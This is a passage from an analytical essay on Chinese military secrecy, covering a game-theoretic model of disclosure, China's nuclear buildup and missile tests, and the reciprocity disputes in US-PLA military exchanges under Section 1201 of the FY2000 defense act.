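If disclosure also harms strong states, silence can protect weak states again. Suppose a strong state gains 2 points from being known as strong and would lose 1 if pressed. Disclosure then benefits it by at most 3 points. If disclosure also does 4 points of harm, perhaps by showing rivals how to defeat the state's weapons, no strong state will disclose, and half of the silent states will again be strong. If the harm is only 1 point, every strong state will disclose and the weak ones will be exposed. If the harm is between 2 and 3 points, a strong state will stay silent while its rival sees silence as normal, but will disclose once the rival treats silence as a sign of weakness.

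Teng cited the F-117 as an example of American secrecy and said the United States hid the aircraft partly so that it would be a trump card in war. If the world's strongest military hides some of its best weapons, a rival can't assume that a military is weak just because it says nothing about a particular weapon.

How much a state loses by disclosing, however, depends on what it discloses. The United States lost very little by publishing its warhead total in 2010, and Teng reported that many analysts saw the announcement as an attempt to make China and others follow. Even without an agreed rule, a strong state that discloses something at almost no loss to itself can make silence look worse for a weaker state that would lose more by disclosing the same thing. Lu's complaint that strong countries use transparency to apply pressure is reasonable in such cases, even if the strong country only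 wanted to set a good example.

The example also depends on what the rival believed to begin with. If the rival had started out 70 percent sure that a state was weak, that state's silence would not have protected it. Secrecy is most useful to a state whose rival is genuinely unsure of its strength.

### Worst-case planning and the risk of war

In the example the rival can only press or hold back, but a real rival can also build more weapons. Secrecy may provoke a buildup that leaves the weaker side worse off than disclosure would have. This is the main difficulty with arguing that a uniform standard favors the strong because disclosure exposes the weak.

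There is some evidence of this. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds that uncertainty about China's growing arsenal has led some US officials to assume the worst, including that China has abandoned its no-first-use policy and wants as many weapons as the United States. The study considers this explanation possible but not necessarily the most likely. Wu makes a similar criticism from the Chinese side, writing that because China discloses so little, some foreign scholars mistakenly think it may have many more warheads than most estimates suggest, and so oppose cuts in their own countries' arsenals.

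The Union of Concerned Scientists suggested that ambiguity might help China against the United States but seriously harm its relations with its neighbors. Some countries without nuclear weapons have civilian nuclear programs that would help them build these weapons, and China's actions will affect whether they try.

Chinese writers reply that disclosure would not reduce the suspicion. Chen Zhou, whom Wu quotes, argues that as long as China is growing quickly and trust is lacking, Western countries will keep finding pretexts to accuse it, however much it publishes. In 2010 Teng asked why Washington pressed China about its arsenal so much harder than it pressed Britain or France, which also kept details secret. Teng answered that Americans feared China's rise and that the demand for transparency expressed this fear.

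Teng is partly right. Americans don't worry about British warheads because they trust Britain, and a table of Chinese warhead numbers would not create that trust. But secrecy can make an existing fear worse. In the same article, Teng assured readers that China would not greatly increase its number of nuclear weapons in the foreseeable future. The estimated stockpile has since more than doubled, so the Americans who planned for a larger force were closer to the truth than those who accepted this assurance. Teng may have been sincere, but outsiders can learn little from a researcher's sincerity about what the government will decide later.

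The other objection is that secrecy can lead to war, which challenges the conclusion that a weak state may simply refuse. In theory, if two rivals agreed on who would win a war and how much each would lose, they could usually settle their dispute without fighting, on terms that reflected this. When one of them hides its strength, the other may demand more than it would if it knew that strength. In the example above, a rival that assumes a silent state is weak will sometimes press a strong one by mistake, and the strong state may decide to fight. This is why Mastro found China's secrecy puzzling.

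The writers she surveyed believe instead that transparency makes war more likely while power is shifting. Both views could be true, because a state that can't see its rival's strength may make demands the rival will resist, and a stronger state that can see its rival growing may be tempted to strike before it loses its lead. Which danger seems greater to people depends mostly on whether they think the United States would use force to stop China's rise. A Chinese strategist who thinks it would has good reason to prefer secrecy, but an American who finds the idea absurd will see that secrecy as a needless risk or a sign that China is planning something.

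Some Chinese scholars answer that transparency would not prevent a war. According to the Carnegie Endowment volume's summary, Chen Dingding thinks that people overestimate its role and that only mutual strategic restraint can keep China and the United States out of conflict. China's government takes a similar position. Its delegation in Geneva said in 2008 and 2009 that transparency in armaments does not necessarily bring security, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs warned in 2026 that "inappropriate transparency may also undermine strategic stability".

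Restraint probably matters more than transparency. Two governments could know everything about each other's forces and still fight over Taiwan, and they could keep many secrets and stay at peace if they left each other alone. But restraint reassures others only if they can see it. If China decides not to build 200 missiles and nobody outside China can tell, American planners will probably assume it is building them.

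## Whether China has become more open as it has grown stronger

If China keeps military secrets because it is weak, it should disclose more as it grows stronger. Kardon predicted roughly this in 2010, after finding that some Chinese officers and commentators had begun to recommend openness. They still believed that transparency favors the strong, but they thought China was becoming strong enough to benefit from it.

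Some of them wanted to use openness for deterrence. In July 2010 the *Global Times*, a party-owned newspaper, published an editorial on Chinese naval exercises under the headline "Transparent drills add edge to deterrence". Others were thinking of the public at home. Luo Yuan, who in 2007 had wanted the biggest military powers to disclose first, now cited the Chinese people's "right to know" how their government spends money on the military. He also expected news of the PLA's achievements to "nurture patriotism". Another commentator, Liu Xiao, complained that foreign officials and journalists had better access to China's military than ordinary Chinese people did. Kardon thought Liu was partly trying to build support for defense spending as its growth slowed.

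### Display and disclosure

The PLA could deter rivals and please the public without revealing much. Kardon therefore distinguished display, which shows that a weapon exists, from disclosure, which helps outsiders judge what a military can do with it.

In October 2009 China showed 52 new weapon systems at a parade in Beijing. The defense ministry called the parade "an important move by which China increases its military transparency". Chinese audiences were impressed, but informed foreign observers saw little evidence that the PLA could use the weapons effectively in combat. Li Daguang, an expert at China's National Defense University, likewise said that "parades are not actual war".

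A realistic exercise announced in advance would be more convincing than a parade, but it could fail in public. Kardon suspected this was one reason the PLA preferred parades. If so, a military that doubts its own strength may put on more displays while disclosing less, so the prediction has to be tested by whether China discloses more, rather than by how many parades it holds.

### What the PLA opened up after 2010

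At first, China did disclose somewhat more about its military. Wang's *Evaluating China's New Military Transparency and Openness*, a study for the US Army, reports that China's 2013 defense white paper gave the numbers of people in its army, navy and air force for the first time, along with the designations of its army corps and its main types of missile. Five years earlier, the study notes, China had left out even the PLA's total size. The Strategist noted that the defense ministry also opened its monthly press conference to foreign journalists in 2014.

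China's publicity for its nuclear submarines in October 2013 was mostly display. State television showed the inside of the submarines for the first time, and several official newspapers ran long front-page articles. But the photographs apparently showed first-generation boats, several decades old, rather than the newer Type 094, which the navy had already deployed. Wang observes that Chinese officials would consider this real transparency, though Americans would not.

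The coverage also differed by language. *China Daily* reported in English that China's submarine technology lagged behind that of the United States, Russia, Britain and France, while a Chinese-language newspaper quoted Rear Admiral Yin Zhuo as saying that it was about level with Britain's and France's. Foreigners could not rely on either account to judge how good the submarines were.

### The growth of the nuclear force

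Since then China's nuclear force has grown much faster than what China says about it, and the figures here all come from outside China. Zhang puts the arsenal at about 290 warheads in 2019, somewhat more than the Pentagon estimated for the following year. Choi (2026) reports in *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute agrees with the current estimate of 620. In December 2025 the Pentagon said that production had slowed in 2024 but kept its forecast of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 (Breaking Defense, 2025).

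Outsiders also found the missile silos. Since March 2020 China has been building three silo fields in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. Analysts including Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, and separately Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen, published the discovery in 2021, using commercial satellite images. American intelligence agencies may well have known earlier, but the Pentagon's annual report did not give the fields' location and layout until December 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025).

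China can't hide 320 silos spaced about three kilometers apart in a desert, but it can hide what is inside them. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in images from several satellite companies, though they add that it may have taken place unseen. This secrecy protects the force, because an attacker who didn't know which silos were empty would have to aim at all of them to be sure of destroying every missile.

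Secrecy may also have hidden faults. In early 2024 journalists reported an American intelligence finding that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly. That spring, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, which they think were probably for repairs to the lids. Both the military and the corrupt officials would have reason to keep foreigners away from faulty silos.

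In July 2021, the PLA tested a weapon that flew about 40,000 kilometers around the world and, according to the Pentagon, came close to striking its target. The test was a good opportunity to deter by showing strength, but the public learned of it from a press report. China may have preferred to keep one of its most advanced weapons secret, as the United States once did with its stealth fighter.

China has become less open about its nuclear materials. It stopped reporting on its plutonium after 2017, and those reports would be useful now. According to estimates used by Kristensen and colleagues, China's existing weapon materials could support about 1,000 warheads, but a much larger arsenal would need new production. China is building two reactors that could, by some estimates, yield more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. It says they are for civilian use only.

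Zhang finds that Chinese leaders settled the scale of the new nuclear force during the military reforms of 2015–16. If this is right, China was more open about plutonium when its force was small than after it had decided to build a large one. That timing would contradict the simple prediction that strength brings openness, and would fit better with the idea that a rising power is most secretive about how strong it expects to become.

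### The missile tests of 2024 and 2026

In September 2024 China launched an intercontinental missile from Hainan Island into the Pacific, its first such test since 1980. It warned the United States, France and some other countries in advance, which surprised Kristensen and colleagues. It did not warn Japan or the Philippines, which are much closer. The Pentagon later identified the missile as a DF-31B, a type it had previously described only as in development.

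This was a real change in behavior. Advance notice makes it less likely that another country will mistake a test for an attack. But it reveals very little about the size of the force, so China could give notice without exposing the secrets it guards most closely.

China fired another missile into the Pacific on July 6, 2026, this time from a submarine. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) counts this as China's third missile test there. Xinhua's official announcement, *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026), gave the time of launch and said the missile carried a dummy warhead and landed where the navy intended. It did not identify the missile or give its launch point or range.

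A Chinese defense spokesperson said that China's advance notice of its submarine missile test showed the "openness and transparency" of its armed forces, according to Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026). The US State Department complained that the notice came only hours before the launch and lacked key details that established nuclear powers normally provide, according to Frontado's *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch* (2026). Several countries in the region condemned the test.

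Experts disagreed about which missile China had fired. Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military commentator, said that the brief official statement carried "an enormous amount of information". He thought it was a missile China had shown at a parade in 2025, with a range of probably more than 8,000 kilometers, according to Guo and Liang (2026), in *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine*. Kristensen and colleagues believe that it was a JL-2, which flew more than 7,200 kilometers. If they are right, China once again showed the world an old weapon, since the Pentagon thinks that China's submarines no longer carry the JL-2.

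Still, a successful launch is much better evidence of what a submarine can do than a parade is. A launch can also fail publicly, and China reduced that risk by warning only governments beforehand and telling the public 59 minutes after the launch.

### The parade and white paper of 2025

China revealed several new weapon names at its September 2025 parade. It displayed an intercontinental missile labeled DF-61 on a launcher that looked identical to the existing DF-41's, and analysts still don't know how much the missile itself differs. Another vehicle carried a canister marked DF-31BJ. The "J" probably stands for *jing*, the Chinese word for a well, which the PLA also uses for a silo. China may therefore have publicly displayed a silo-based missile while barely acknowledging that it had built the silos.

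China's November 2025 arms control white paper repeats the claim that it keeps only a minimum nuclear force and says that China "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". But China has never said how large a minimum force is or what would count as an arms race, so outsiders can't check either statement, even by counting the silos.

In its April 2026 report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claimed to practice "maximum nuclear transparency without compromising national security". China alone decides what would compromise its security, so it could keep almost anything secret and still make this claim.

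China has been somewhat more open about its conventional forces, releasing personnel figures and allowing tours and press access in the 2010s. But foreigners still have to find out for themselves how well the PLA would fight. To assess its readiness, *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) draws on firsthand accounts from people who have encountered the PLA at sea, in the air and on land, including military operators from the United States, India, Japan and Taiwan.

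### Three explanations for continued secrecy

China may still be secretive because it is weaker than the United States, because a party-run army is used to secrecy, or because it is holding information back as something to trade. These explanations lead to different expectations about whether China will become more open as it grows stronger.

| Reason for secrecy | When China should disclose more | What it should still hide |
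|---|---|---|
| Weakness | When its forces are more secure | Facts that would help an attacker |
| Habit | When party leaders order it | Even facts that outsiders already know |
| Bargaining | When it gets something in return | Facts that the other side would pay for |

Weakness explains much of China's secrecy if China is compared with the United States rather than with its own past. A consultancy's December 2026 report found that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. But China's 620 warheads are about a sixth of the American stockpile of roughly 3,700. Zhang argues that China is building more mainly because it fears an American first strike backed by missile defenses. A government with that fear might well publish the size of its army but still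 hide which of its missile silos are loaded.

Anyone defending this explanation can always reply that China isn't strong enough yet. Christopher Yeaw, a US arms control official, said in 2026 that China might reach parity with the United States within four or five years, and complained that nobody knew its "endpoint", WTOP reported. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that the buildup will lead to parity. They point out that even 1,500 warheads, which the Pentagon once projected for 2035 but has dropped from its recent reports, would be less than half the American stockpile. But secrecy about the total number of warheads should lose most of its military value well before parity.

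Habit best explains why China says so little about the silo fields. An attacker already knows where they are, and China can't win concessions from the United States by disclosing a fact that anyone with satellite images can check. Kardon mentioned the Communist tradition of tightly scripted public messages, and an official in such a system takes a risk by confirming anything without permission. Another possible reason is that Chinese diplomats would find it harder to talk about a minimum force if they also had to discuss 320 new silos.

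China broke with its usual practice both when it gave notice of the 2024 test and when it stopped reporting its plutonium, so habit does not explain either change. Both were presumably deliberate decisions, but they need not have been part of a larger plan. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, argues that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the nuclear relationship, more than deliberate strategic design does. If so, Americans may see more calculation in Chinese silence than there is.

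Older cases give the bargaining explanation some support. The PLA accepted visits and talks in the 1980s to get American technology, and China returned to the UN arms register once the United States stopped listing its sales to Taiwan there. China also halted nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, so it evidently treats the talks themselves as something to grant or withhold.

In nuclear diplomacy, China asks for American disarmament. Its disarmament ambassador repeated in October 2026 that the state with the largest arsenal should make "drastic and substantive reductions", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). The following month President Trump said that Chinese officials, when asked to stop building nuclear weapons, had asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 of its own. That cut would leave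 the United States with about 1,700, still nearly three times China's present force.

Trump made this remark on the day he met Xi and President Putin in Shenzhen, where the three agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control. The omission may mean China has become more willing to bargain, though a single omission is weak evidence. In Trump's account, the Chinese were offering to limit their weapons, not to disclose how many they had.

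In October 2026, CNN reported that China had proposed reciprocal visits to Chinese and US nuclear weapons laboratories. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) says that senior Chinese officials denied this. China's foreign ministry also publicly denied the reports. If CNN was right, China was willing to exchange a kind of access that it has usually refused. There is still no confirmed case of China offering nuclear information in return for something else.

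A rounded warhead total would help to settle the question, because China could publish one without revealing where any weapon is. If China published a total after filling its silos, without asking for anything, weakness would look like the main reason for its earlier secrecy. If it did so only in return for American cuts or limits on missile defense, the bargaining explanation would gain much support. If it has 1,000 warheads in 2030, most of them on missiles that could survive an attack, and still refuses to give a number whatever it is offered in return, neither weakness nor bargaining would explain much of its secrecy.

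## Reciprocity and the count of who was shown what

The American and Chinese militaries have bargained since the 1990s over what counts as a fair exchange of access. *Going Nowhere Slowly*, a study of their relations from 1994 to 2001, compares each cycle of contact to a roller coaster. The cycle climbs slowly while negotiators settle the basis for the exchanges and how many to hold, peaks with a meeting of defense ministers, and then rushes downhill through a flurry of visits. Agreeing on a number of visits is easy enough, but whether they make a fair exchange depends on what reciprocity means, and people have used the word in at least three ways.

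### Same site, same value or same courtesy

In its simplest form, reciprocity means that if Chinese officers see an American fighter base, American officers see a Chinese one. RAND also described "value-based reciprocity", in which what each side shows can differ in type but should matter equally. For example, Americans might see a base for Su-27 fighters while Chinese officers received briefings on logistics. Reciprocity can also mean equal courtesy, so that guests of the same rank get the same ceremony and access to leaders.

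A visit can be reciprocal in one of these senses but not in another. In June 2008 a group of senior American sergeants and petty officers made the first visit of its kind to China. The PLA sent what it called a matching delegation that autumn, but a major general led it and only three of its 13 members were enlisted, according to Kan. The visits nominally matched, but the Americans learned much less than they might have about how Chinese sergeants work.

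Officer education had a similar problem. American military schools tended to put foreign students in classes with Americans, while Chinese schools taught foreigners separately until about 2009. Both sides could say they welcomed foreign officers, but before then only the American schools let them get to know their hosts' officers in class.

Two militaries can match each other's courtesies exactly without either one revealing anything. When China's defense minister, General Cao Gangchuan, visited Washington in 2003, the PLA wanted him to receive the same treatment as an earlier minister, who had met President Clinton. President Bush dropped in on one of Cao's meetings for five minutes. A few months later the top American officer visited Beijing, and Jiang Zemin, then chairman of the Central Military Commission, met him briefly too.

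Two visits in 1997 caused more resentment. In May General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked in a speech in Beijing for a more equal exchange of information, but his hosts gave him only a limited view of the airborne unit he visited. In August his Chinese counterpart received a 19-gun salute in Washington and boarded a nuclear attack submarine. When a more senior Chinese general came the next year, Defense Secretary Cohen restricted what the general could see, under rules known as the "Shali Prohibitions".

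The two militaries cannot always exchange like for like. In 2000 the PLA's Academy of Military Science sent a delegation to tour American headquarters and schools, but the US military has no equivalent academy that could send one in return.

### RAND's count of visits

In 2003 the Pentagon told Congress that since the 1980s China had shown American delegations only "showcase" units, and never advanced units or realistic exercises. RAND tested a similar Pentagon claim from 2002 against the Pentagon's own records. It counted 51 PLA units that Americans visited from 1993 to 1999, and 137 visits by PLA delegations to American units from 1994 to 1999. RAND's text says the 137 visits were to 73 different units, but its table has only 71 entries, and five places appear twice, so the number is about 66.

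The Chinese list includes some important units. Americans saw an air division in Guangzhou that flew the F-8II, the only Chinese aircraft that could then refuel in flight. They also saw one of China's two active marine brigades and the center where its air force tested new aircraft and devised tactics. Other units they saw were less well equipped, such as the 179th Infantry Division in Nanjing. RAND concluded that the Pentagon's statement "appears to be inaccurate".

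The 179th is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a host can choose a division that drills well, whatever its equipment. RAND's table lists American visits to it only in 1997 and 1998, but Kan's chronology also records two American delegations in 1994 and three in 2007 and 2008. At least seven American delegations therefore saw this unit between 1994 and 2008, which suggests that the PLA was used to showing it.

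Americans also complained that the PLA kept taking delegations to the same places. RAND could not confirm this, because the records gave only the years in which Americans had visited each unit. In its table, 18 of the 51 Chinese units appear in more than one year. Everyone RAND interviewed said repeat visits were a problem, and the visits missing from the table suggest that they were more common than it shows.

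The Americans were partly to blame for being shown the same bases repeatedly. Their delegations had little time and wanted to go to the same cities, so they saw the bases close to Beijing or near the terracotta warriors in Xi'an. The PLA dealt with each delegation separately, and the visitors often hadn't seen the base before, even if several earlier delegations had.

In its 2002 report, the Pentagon said that Americans had never seen any operational Chinese units, which RAND's list contradicts. In its 2003 report, it said instead that they had never seen operational training or realistic exercises, which is close to what RAND found. Chinese officers had watched unscripted American training on several occasions, while Americans had attended one Chinese exercise, in November 2000. People disagreed about whether the PLA had staged it.

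### What the count leaves out

The count gives every place equal weight, though the 51 Chinese units include the PLA's military museum in Beijing and the American ones include the reserve officer training program at Princeton University. Pacific Command's headquarters in Hawaii, the US National Defense University and West Point account for 30 of the 137 Chinese visits, so the total exaggerates how often Chinese officers saw American combat forces. But the American list omits individual ships, including the aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines that Chinese officers toured.

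The count also doesn't measure what the guests learned. American briefers typically gave exact numbers of people and equipment, while Chinese briefers, with officers from the Foreign Affairs Office listening, gave approximate ones. Chinese officers were guarded even as guests. In 1997, members of one delegation to the United States would not say what type of aircraft they flew or which province they came from.

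RAND thought the real imbalance was in the content of visits and access to real training, more than in the number or type of bases. This is probably right, but it is much harder to prove than a difference between two totals. RAND had the itineraries of Chinese delegations but no Chinese account of what those delegations had found useful.

The Americans didn't always try to learn much. Before a senior PLA general visited Hawaii in July 1997, Pacific Command listed its goals for the visit. They included demonstrating its "military prowess" and giving the general a better understanding of its strategy and training, but not learning about the PLA. The PLA's goals were to build a relationship with the command and to learn how American forces organized and trained. The visit could therefore have met both sides' goals and still been one-sided.

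### The refusals of 1998 and 1999

Both militaries also turned down requests. In January 1998, China let Cohen tour the air defense center in Beijing but refused to show him its national command center. That May, General Michael Ryan, the US Air Force's chief of staff, made three requests: to fly an Su-27, to see how Chinese units were absorbing this new Russian fighter, and to learn about the F-10, a fighter China was developing. China refused all three but let him fly an F-7, a much older design.

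The PLA meanwhile wanted to watch two American divisions train at the National Training Center, a stretch of California desert where army units fight mock battles. The US Army resisted, arguing that the PLA was asking for more access than other countries got, would learn things useful in war, and was unlikely to offer anything similar. Army officials reportedly felt that Cohen and Admiral Joseph Prueher, the head of Pacific Command, were pressing them to agree. The Pentagon refused the request in March 1999. That month it let a Chinese delegation visit the Nevada base that hosts Red Flag, a large air combat exercise, but did not let the delegation watch the exercise.

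Chinese officials can fairly cite these cases when Americans accuse them of secrecy, and RAND reports that they do complain about American refusals. But a Chinese delegation had visited the training center and observed Red Flag in November 1994, so the Pentagon was withdrawing access it had once given, whereas China was protecting things it had never shown Americans.

### The list of first-time openings

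China did open more of its military over time. Kan lists the occasions from 1995 to 2014 when American visitors got access that China had not given before:

| Year | What China opened |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Satellite control center in Xi'an |
| 1997 | Headquarters of the Guangzhou Military Region |
| 1998 | Beijing region's air defense command center; 47th Group Army |
| 2000 | Armored forces academy, with a Type 96 tank |
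| 2003 | Training base in Inner Mongolia; naval port of Zhanjiang |
| 2004 | Control center for China's space program |
| 2005 | Missile force headquarters |
| 2006 | 39th Group Army; FB-7 fighter |
| 2007 | Su-27 fighter; Type 99 tank; Jining air base; Song-class submarine; Luzhou-class destroyer |
| 2011 | M-11 short-range missile; Yuan-class submarine |
| 2012 | 121st Infantry Division |
| 2014 | Aircraft carrier *Liaoning* |

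Not all of these were firsts. RAND's table lists American visits to the Xi'an satellite center in 1993 and 1994, before its supposed opening. Both sides had some reason to exaggerate, since the host could take credit for a concession and the guest could report a success.

The list is still good evidence against the claim that China showed Americans nothing of value. It includes submarines, modern tanks and a carrier, and China opened more in 2007 than in any other year. But access could come slowly. In March 2007 General Peter Pace, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, became the first American official to sit in a Chinese Su-27, nearly nine years after Ryan had asked to fly one.

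In July 2007 China refused to show the commander of US air forces in the Pacific its J-10, a newer fighter that Ryan had asked about under the name F-10. In 2013 another US Air Force chief of staff watched J-10s fly, but did not see the J-20, China's new stealth fighter. The PLA became more open about each aircraft over time, but kept its best aircraft out of sight. The United States was less cautious on at least one occasion, in 2014, when a Chinese air force commander visiting Alaska saw an F-22 stealth fighter.

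### Hagel's visit to the *Liaoning*

The exchange of carrier visits in 2013 and 2014 came closest to satisfying all three meanings of reciprocity. In November 2012 the US secretary of the navy visited China but did not see the *Liaoning*, which had entered service two months earlier. In September 2013 the head of China's navy toured the American carrier *Carl Vinson* in San Diego with the *Liaoning*'s commanding officer and the first pilot to make an arrested landing on the *Liaoning*. They saw the rooms where the *Carl Vinson*'s crew directs combat and operates the arresting gear, which stops aircraft as they land.

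The following April, Hagel became the first foreign official to tour the *Liaoning*, so China had reciprocated with a carrier visit of its own in seven months. The Hudson Institute article on the trip quotes a Pentagon spokesman who hoped the tour was a "harbinger" of others. Admiral Jonathan Greenert, the head of the US Navy, went aboard in July.

The Chinese officers probably gained more than the Americans from the same sort of tour, because China was just learning to operate carriers and the US Navy had done so for decades. During Greenert's visit they asked about carrier tactics, maintenance and crew certification, and he told them that the questions were inappropriate. The Americans did see a ship that no foreign official had boarded before that year, though the *Liaoning* mattered less to Chinese power than the *Carl Vinson* did to American power.

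### Observers at exercises

In June 1998 Presidents Clinton and Jiang agreed that each military would observe some of the other's exercises, on the basis of reciprocity. The next month two PLA observers attended an air exercise in Alaska, and two more watched RIMPAC, the naval exercise off Hawaii, from American ships, including a carrier.

China's invitations came later and usually went to many countries at once. In August 2003 it invited 27 foreign observers, some of them American, to its largest combined-arms training base, in Inner Mongolia. In 2005 it invited observers from 24 countries to another exercise there. But it kept Americans away from its large exercises with Russia in 2005 and 2007. In 2005 it also barred them from a humanitarian exercise in Hong Kong that they had joined for years.

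Admiral William Fallon, then head of Pacific Command, invited the Chinese anyway. In June 2006 a Chinese delegation of 12 watched Valiant Shield, an exercise that brought three American carrier groups near Guam. They boarded the carrier *Ronald Reagan* and saw Guam's air and naval bases. Judged by strict reciprocity, the exchange favored China, which had no carriers in service and had recently shut Americans out of its most comparable exercise. But one American aim in such visits was to deter China, and showing the PLA three carriers served that aim whether or not it reciprocated.

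Some Chinese officers resented being used as an audience for this. RAND quotes one Chinese official who complained, "For the U.S. side transparency means deterrence", and asked why China should do anything to build confidence in return. From this point of view, a tour of American weapons can be a threat, so the visitors owe nothing in return.

By 2012 the PLA wanted to take part in RIMPAC as well as watch it, and asked Pacific Command why it had not been invited. It took part in 2014, over the objections of some members of Congress. The House had voted 286 to 137 against banning spending on exercises that included the PLA. Representative Randy Forbes said he was uneasy about rewarding China while it behaved belligerently toward its neighbors. He was treating an invitation as a reward for good conduct in general, a much broader idea of reciprocity than returning a visit.

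China took part again in 2016. In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew its invitation to that year's exercise, citing Chinese military deployments on disputed islands in the South China Sea. By 2024 the Pentagon's list of contacts also no longer included visits to combat units.

### What each side knows before the visit

An equal exchange of visits can still leave the two sides with unequal knowledge. Chinese officials have long listed American military operations close to China's waters and airspace among the main obstacles to better relations. They object mainly on grounds of sovereignty and safety, but these operations also support an argument against measuring reciprocity by counting visits. American aircraft, ships and satellites already collect information about Chinese forces, and China can't match this near the American coast. If each side then opens one base, the Americans add what they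 see to a much larger stock of intelligence than China has, so on this argument China should be allowed to show less.

A count of what each side was shown leaves out what China learns about American forces in other ways. Congress, the press and the Pentagon publish a great deal about them, and RAND thought that the PLA might have learned much of what it knew by translating American writings on a huge scale. The Hudson Institute article concludes that the PLA would gain little from more American openness. Some Americans have defended lopsided exchanges for a similar reason. They argue that outsiders know so little about the PLA that even a poor visit to a Chinese base may teach them more than a good visit to an American base teaches the Chinese.

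Reconnaissance and visits also produce different kinds of knowledge. A satellite can count the aircraft at a base, but a visitor can ask a pilot how often the aircraft fly. So American surveillance doesn't replace visits to China, and the Pentagon's publications don't replace the PLA's visits to the United States. Neither government will tell the other how much it already knows, so they can't calculate what an equal exchange would be.

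China has also collected intelligence itself, as when it sent an intelligence ship to Hawaii during RIMPAC in 2014. That may have been bad manners for a guest, but the United States could hardly say the ship had no right to be there, since it insists that its own ships may lawfully do the same off China.

### Whether to insist on reciprocity

RAND concluded that the best way to deal with reciprocity was "to remove it as an issue", and admitted that this was a way around the problem. It thought the PLA was unlikely to open up much without trust. American law also limited what the PLA could see, so the United States could no longer offer most of what Chinese officers would value. RAND did not want to hold up talks and other useful contacts for a goal it did not expect to reach.

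It recommended that the Americans prepare better instead. They could ask to visit a particular base six to nine months ahead and send their questions in advance, because Chinese officers who feared breaking secrecy laws would talk more freely once their superiors had approved the subject. One experienced participant said this had worked. The Americans could also stop sending officers who were about to retire, tell delegations what to ask, and make them write reports when they came home. At some meals, the two sides had sat at separate tables.

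In December 2001 two congressional critics, Senator Bob Smith and Representative Dana Rohrabacher, wrote to Defense Secretary Rumsfeld that the exchanges had failed to reduce tensions, lacked reciprocity, and gave the PLA information it could use in war. Their letter came before RAND's study, but it contains the main reply to it. If the United States stops asking for equal access, China has less reason to offer any, and better note-taking won't help a delegation that is shown nothing useful.

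The critics have one good example. In April 2007 the head of China's navy visited the United States and toured a carrier and a nuclear attack submarine. Admiral Michael Mullen, then head of the US Navy, postponed his reciprocal visit to China because the PLA was offering too little substance and access. When he went in August, the PLA let him observe an exercise and board a Song-class submarine and a Luzhou-class destroyer, access that Kan calls unprecedented.

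Other attempts to secure reciprocity achieved less. In March 1998 an American army delegation cut short its visit to China because the PLA had shown it too little, with no obvious effect. Rumsfeld made reciprocity a principle of all military contacts after 2001, but in December 2002 his under secretary for policy, Douglas Feith, said he could not claim progress on it. Several of China's first-time openings came in the next three years. They may have been a delayed response to Rumsfeld's pressure or a result of better political relations, and we can't tell which from the chronology.

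Mullen had some advantages that Rumsfeld's general principle did not provide. The US Navy had just given its Chinese guest a valuable tour, the return visit was still to come, and China evidently wanted it enough to improve the offer. RAND itself suggested a similar arrangement, in which either side could cancel or postpone exchanges if the other failed to offer genuine access. So its advice seems right for the relationship as a whole, where nobody can agree on who has shown more, but too pessimistic about single visits, where an American officer can ask to see a particular submarine and decline to go if China refuses.

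## The US law on what Chinese officers may be shown

American officers who plan an exchange of visits with the PLA can't offer whatever they like. In October 1999 the U.S. Congress limited what they may show, in Section 1201 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000, one of the annual laws that set policy for the armed forces. The secretary of defense may not authorize any contact between American forces and the PLA that would "create a national security risk due to an inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 areas. In slightly simplified wording, they are:

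1. Force projection (sending forces to fight far from home)
2. Nuclear operations
3. Advanced combat operations that combine different arms or services
4. Advanced logistics
5. Defense against chemical and biological weapons, and other capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction
6. Surveillance and reconnaissance
7. Joint warfighting experiments and other work on transforming warfare
8. Military operations in space
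9. Other advanced capabilities of the armed forces
10. Arms sales and transfers of military technology
11. Release of classified or restricted information
12. Access to a Defense Department laboratory

Search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations and exercises are exempt.

### How the test works

A contact that touches on one of the listed areas is illegal only if it inappropriately exposes the PLA to something in that area *and* the exposure creates a risk to national security. Congress did not define "inappropriate" or "risk" and left the secretary to judge both.

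The nuclear item, for example, is about operations. It would clearly cover showing Chinese officers how a submarine crew receives and checks a launch order, but probably not explaining when the United States might use nuclear weapons, which is a matter of policy.

The laboratory item also covers only Defense Department laboratories. Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratory on the Pentagon's exchange plan for 1999, belongs to the Department of Energy, so a Chinese visit there would more likely have fallen under the items on weapons of mass destruction and classified information. The list doesn't mention private laboratories, such as those of AI companies.

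To see how a secretary might apply the test, suppose ten PLA logistics officers ask to spend two days at an American base for large transport planes. They want to tour a plane, hear a lecture on flying aid to earthquake victims, join a relief drill, and see the center that schedules flights for a war overseas.

1. *Is this a contact between American forces and the PLA?* Yes, so the law applies.
2. *Is any of it exempt?* The relief drill is, as a humanitarian exercise. The lecture is neither an operation nor an exercise, so it has to pass the test like everything else.
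3. *Does the rest touch any of the 12 areas?* The plane and the scheduling center both involve force projection and advanced logistics. The lecture is about logistics, but hardly advanced logistics.
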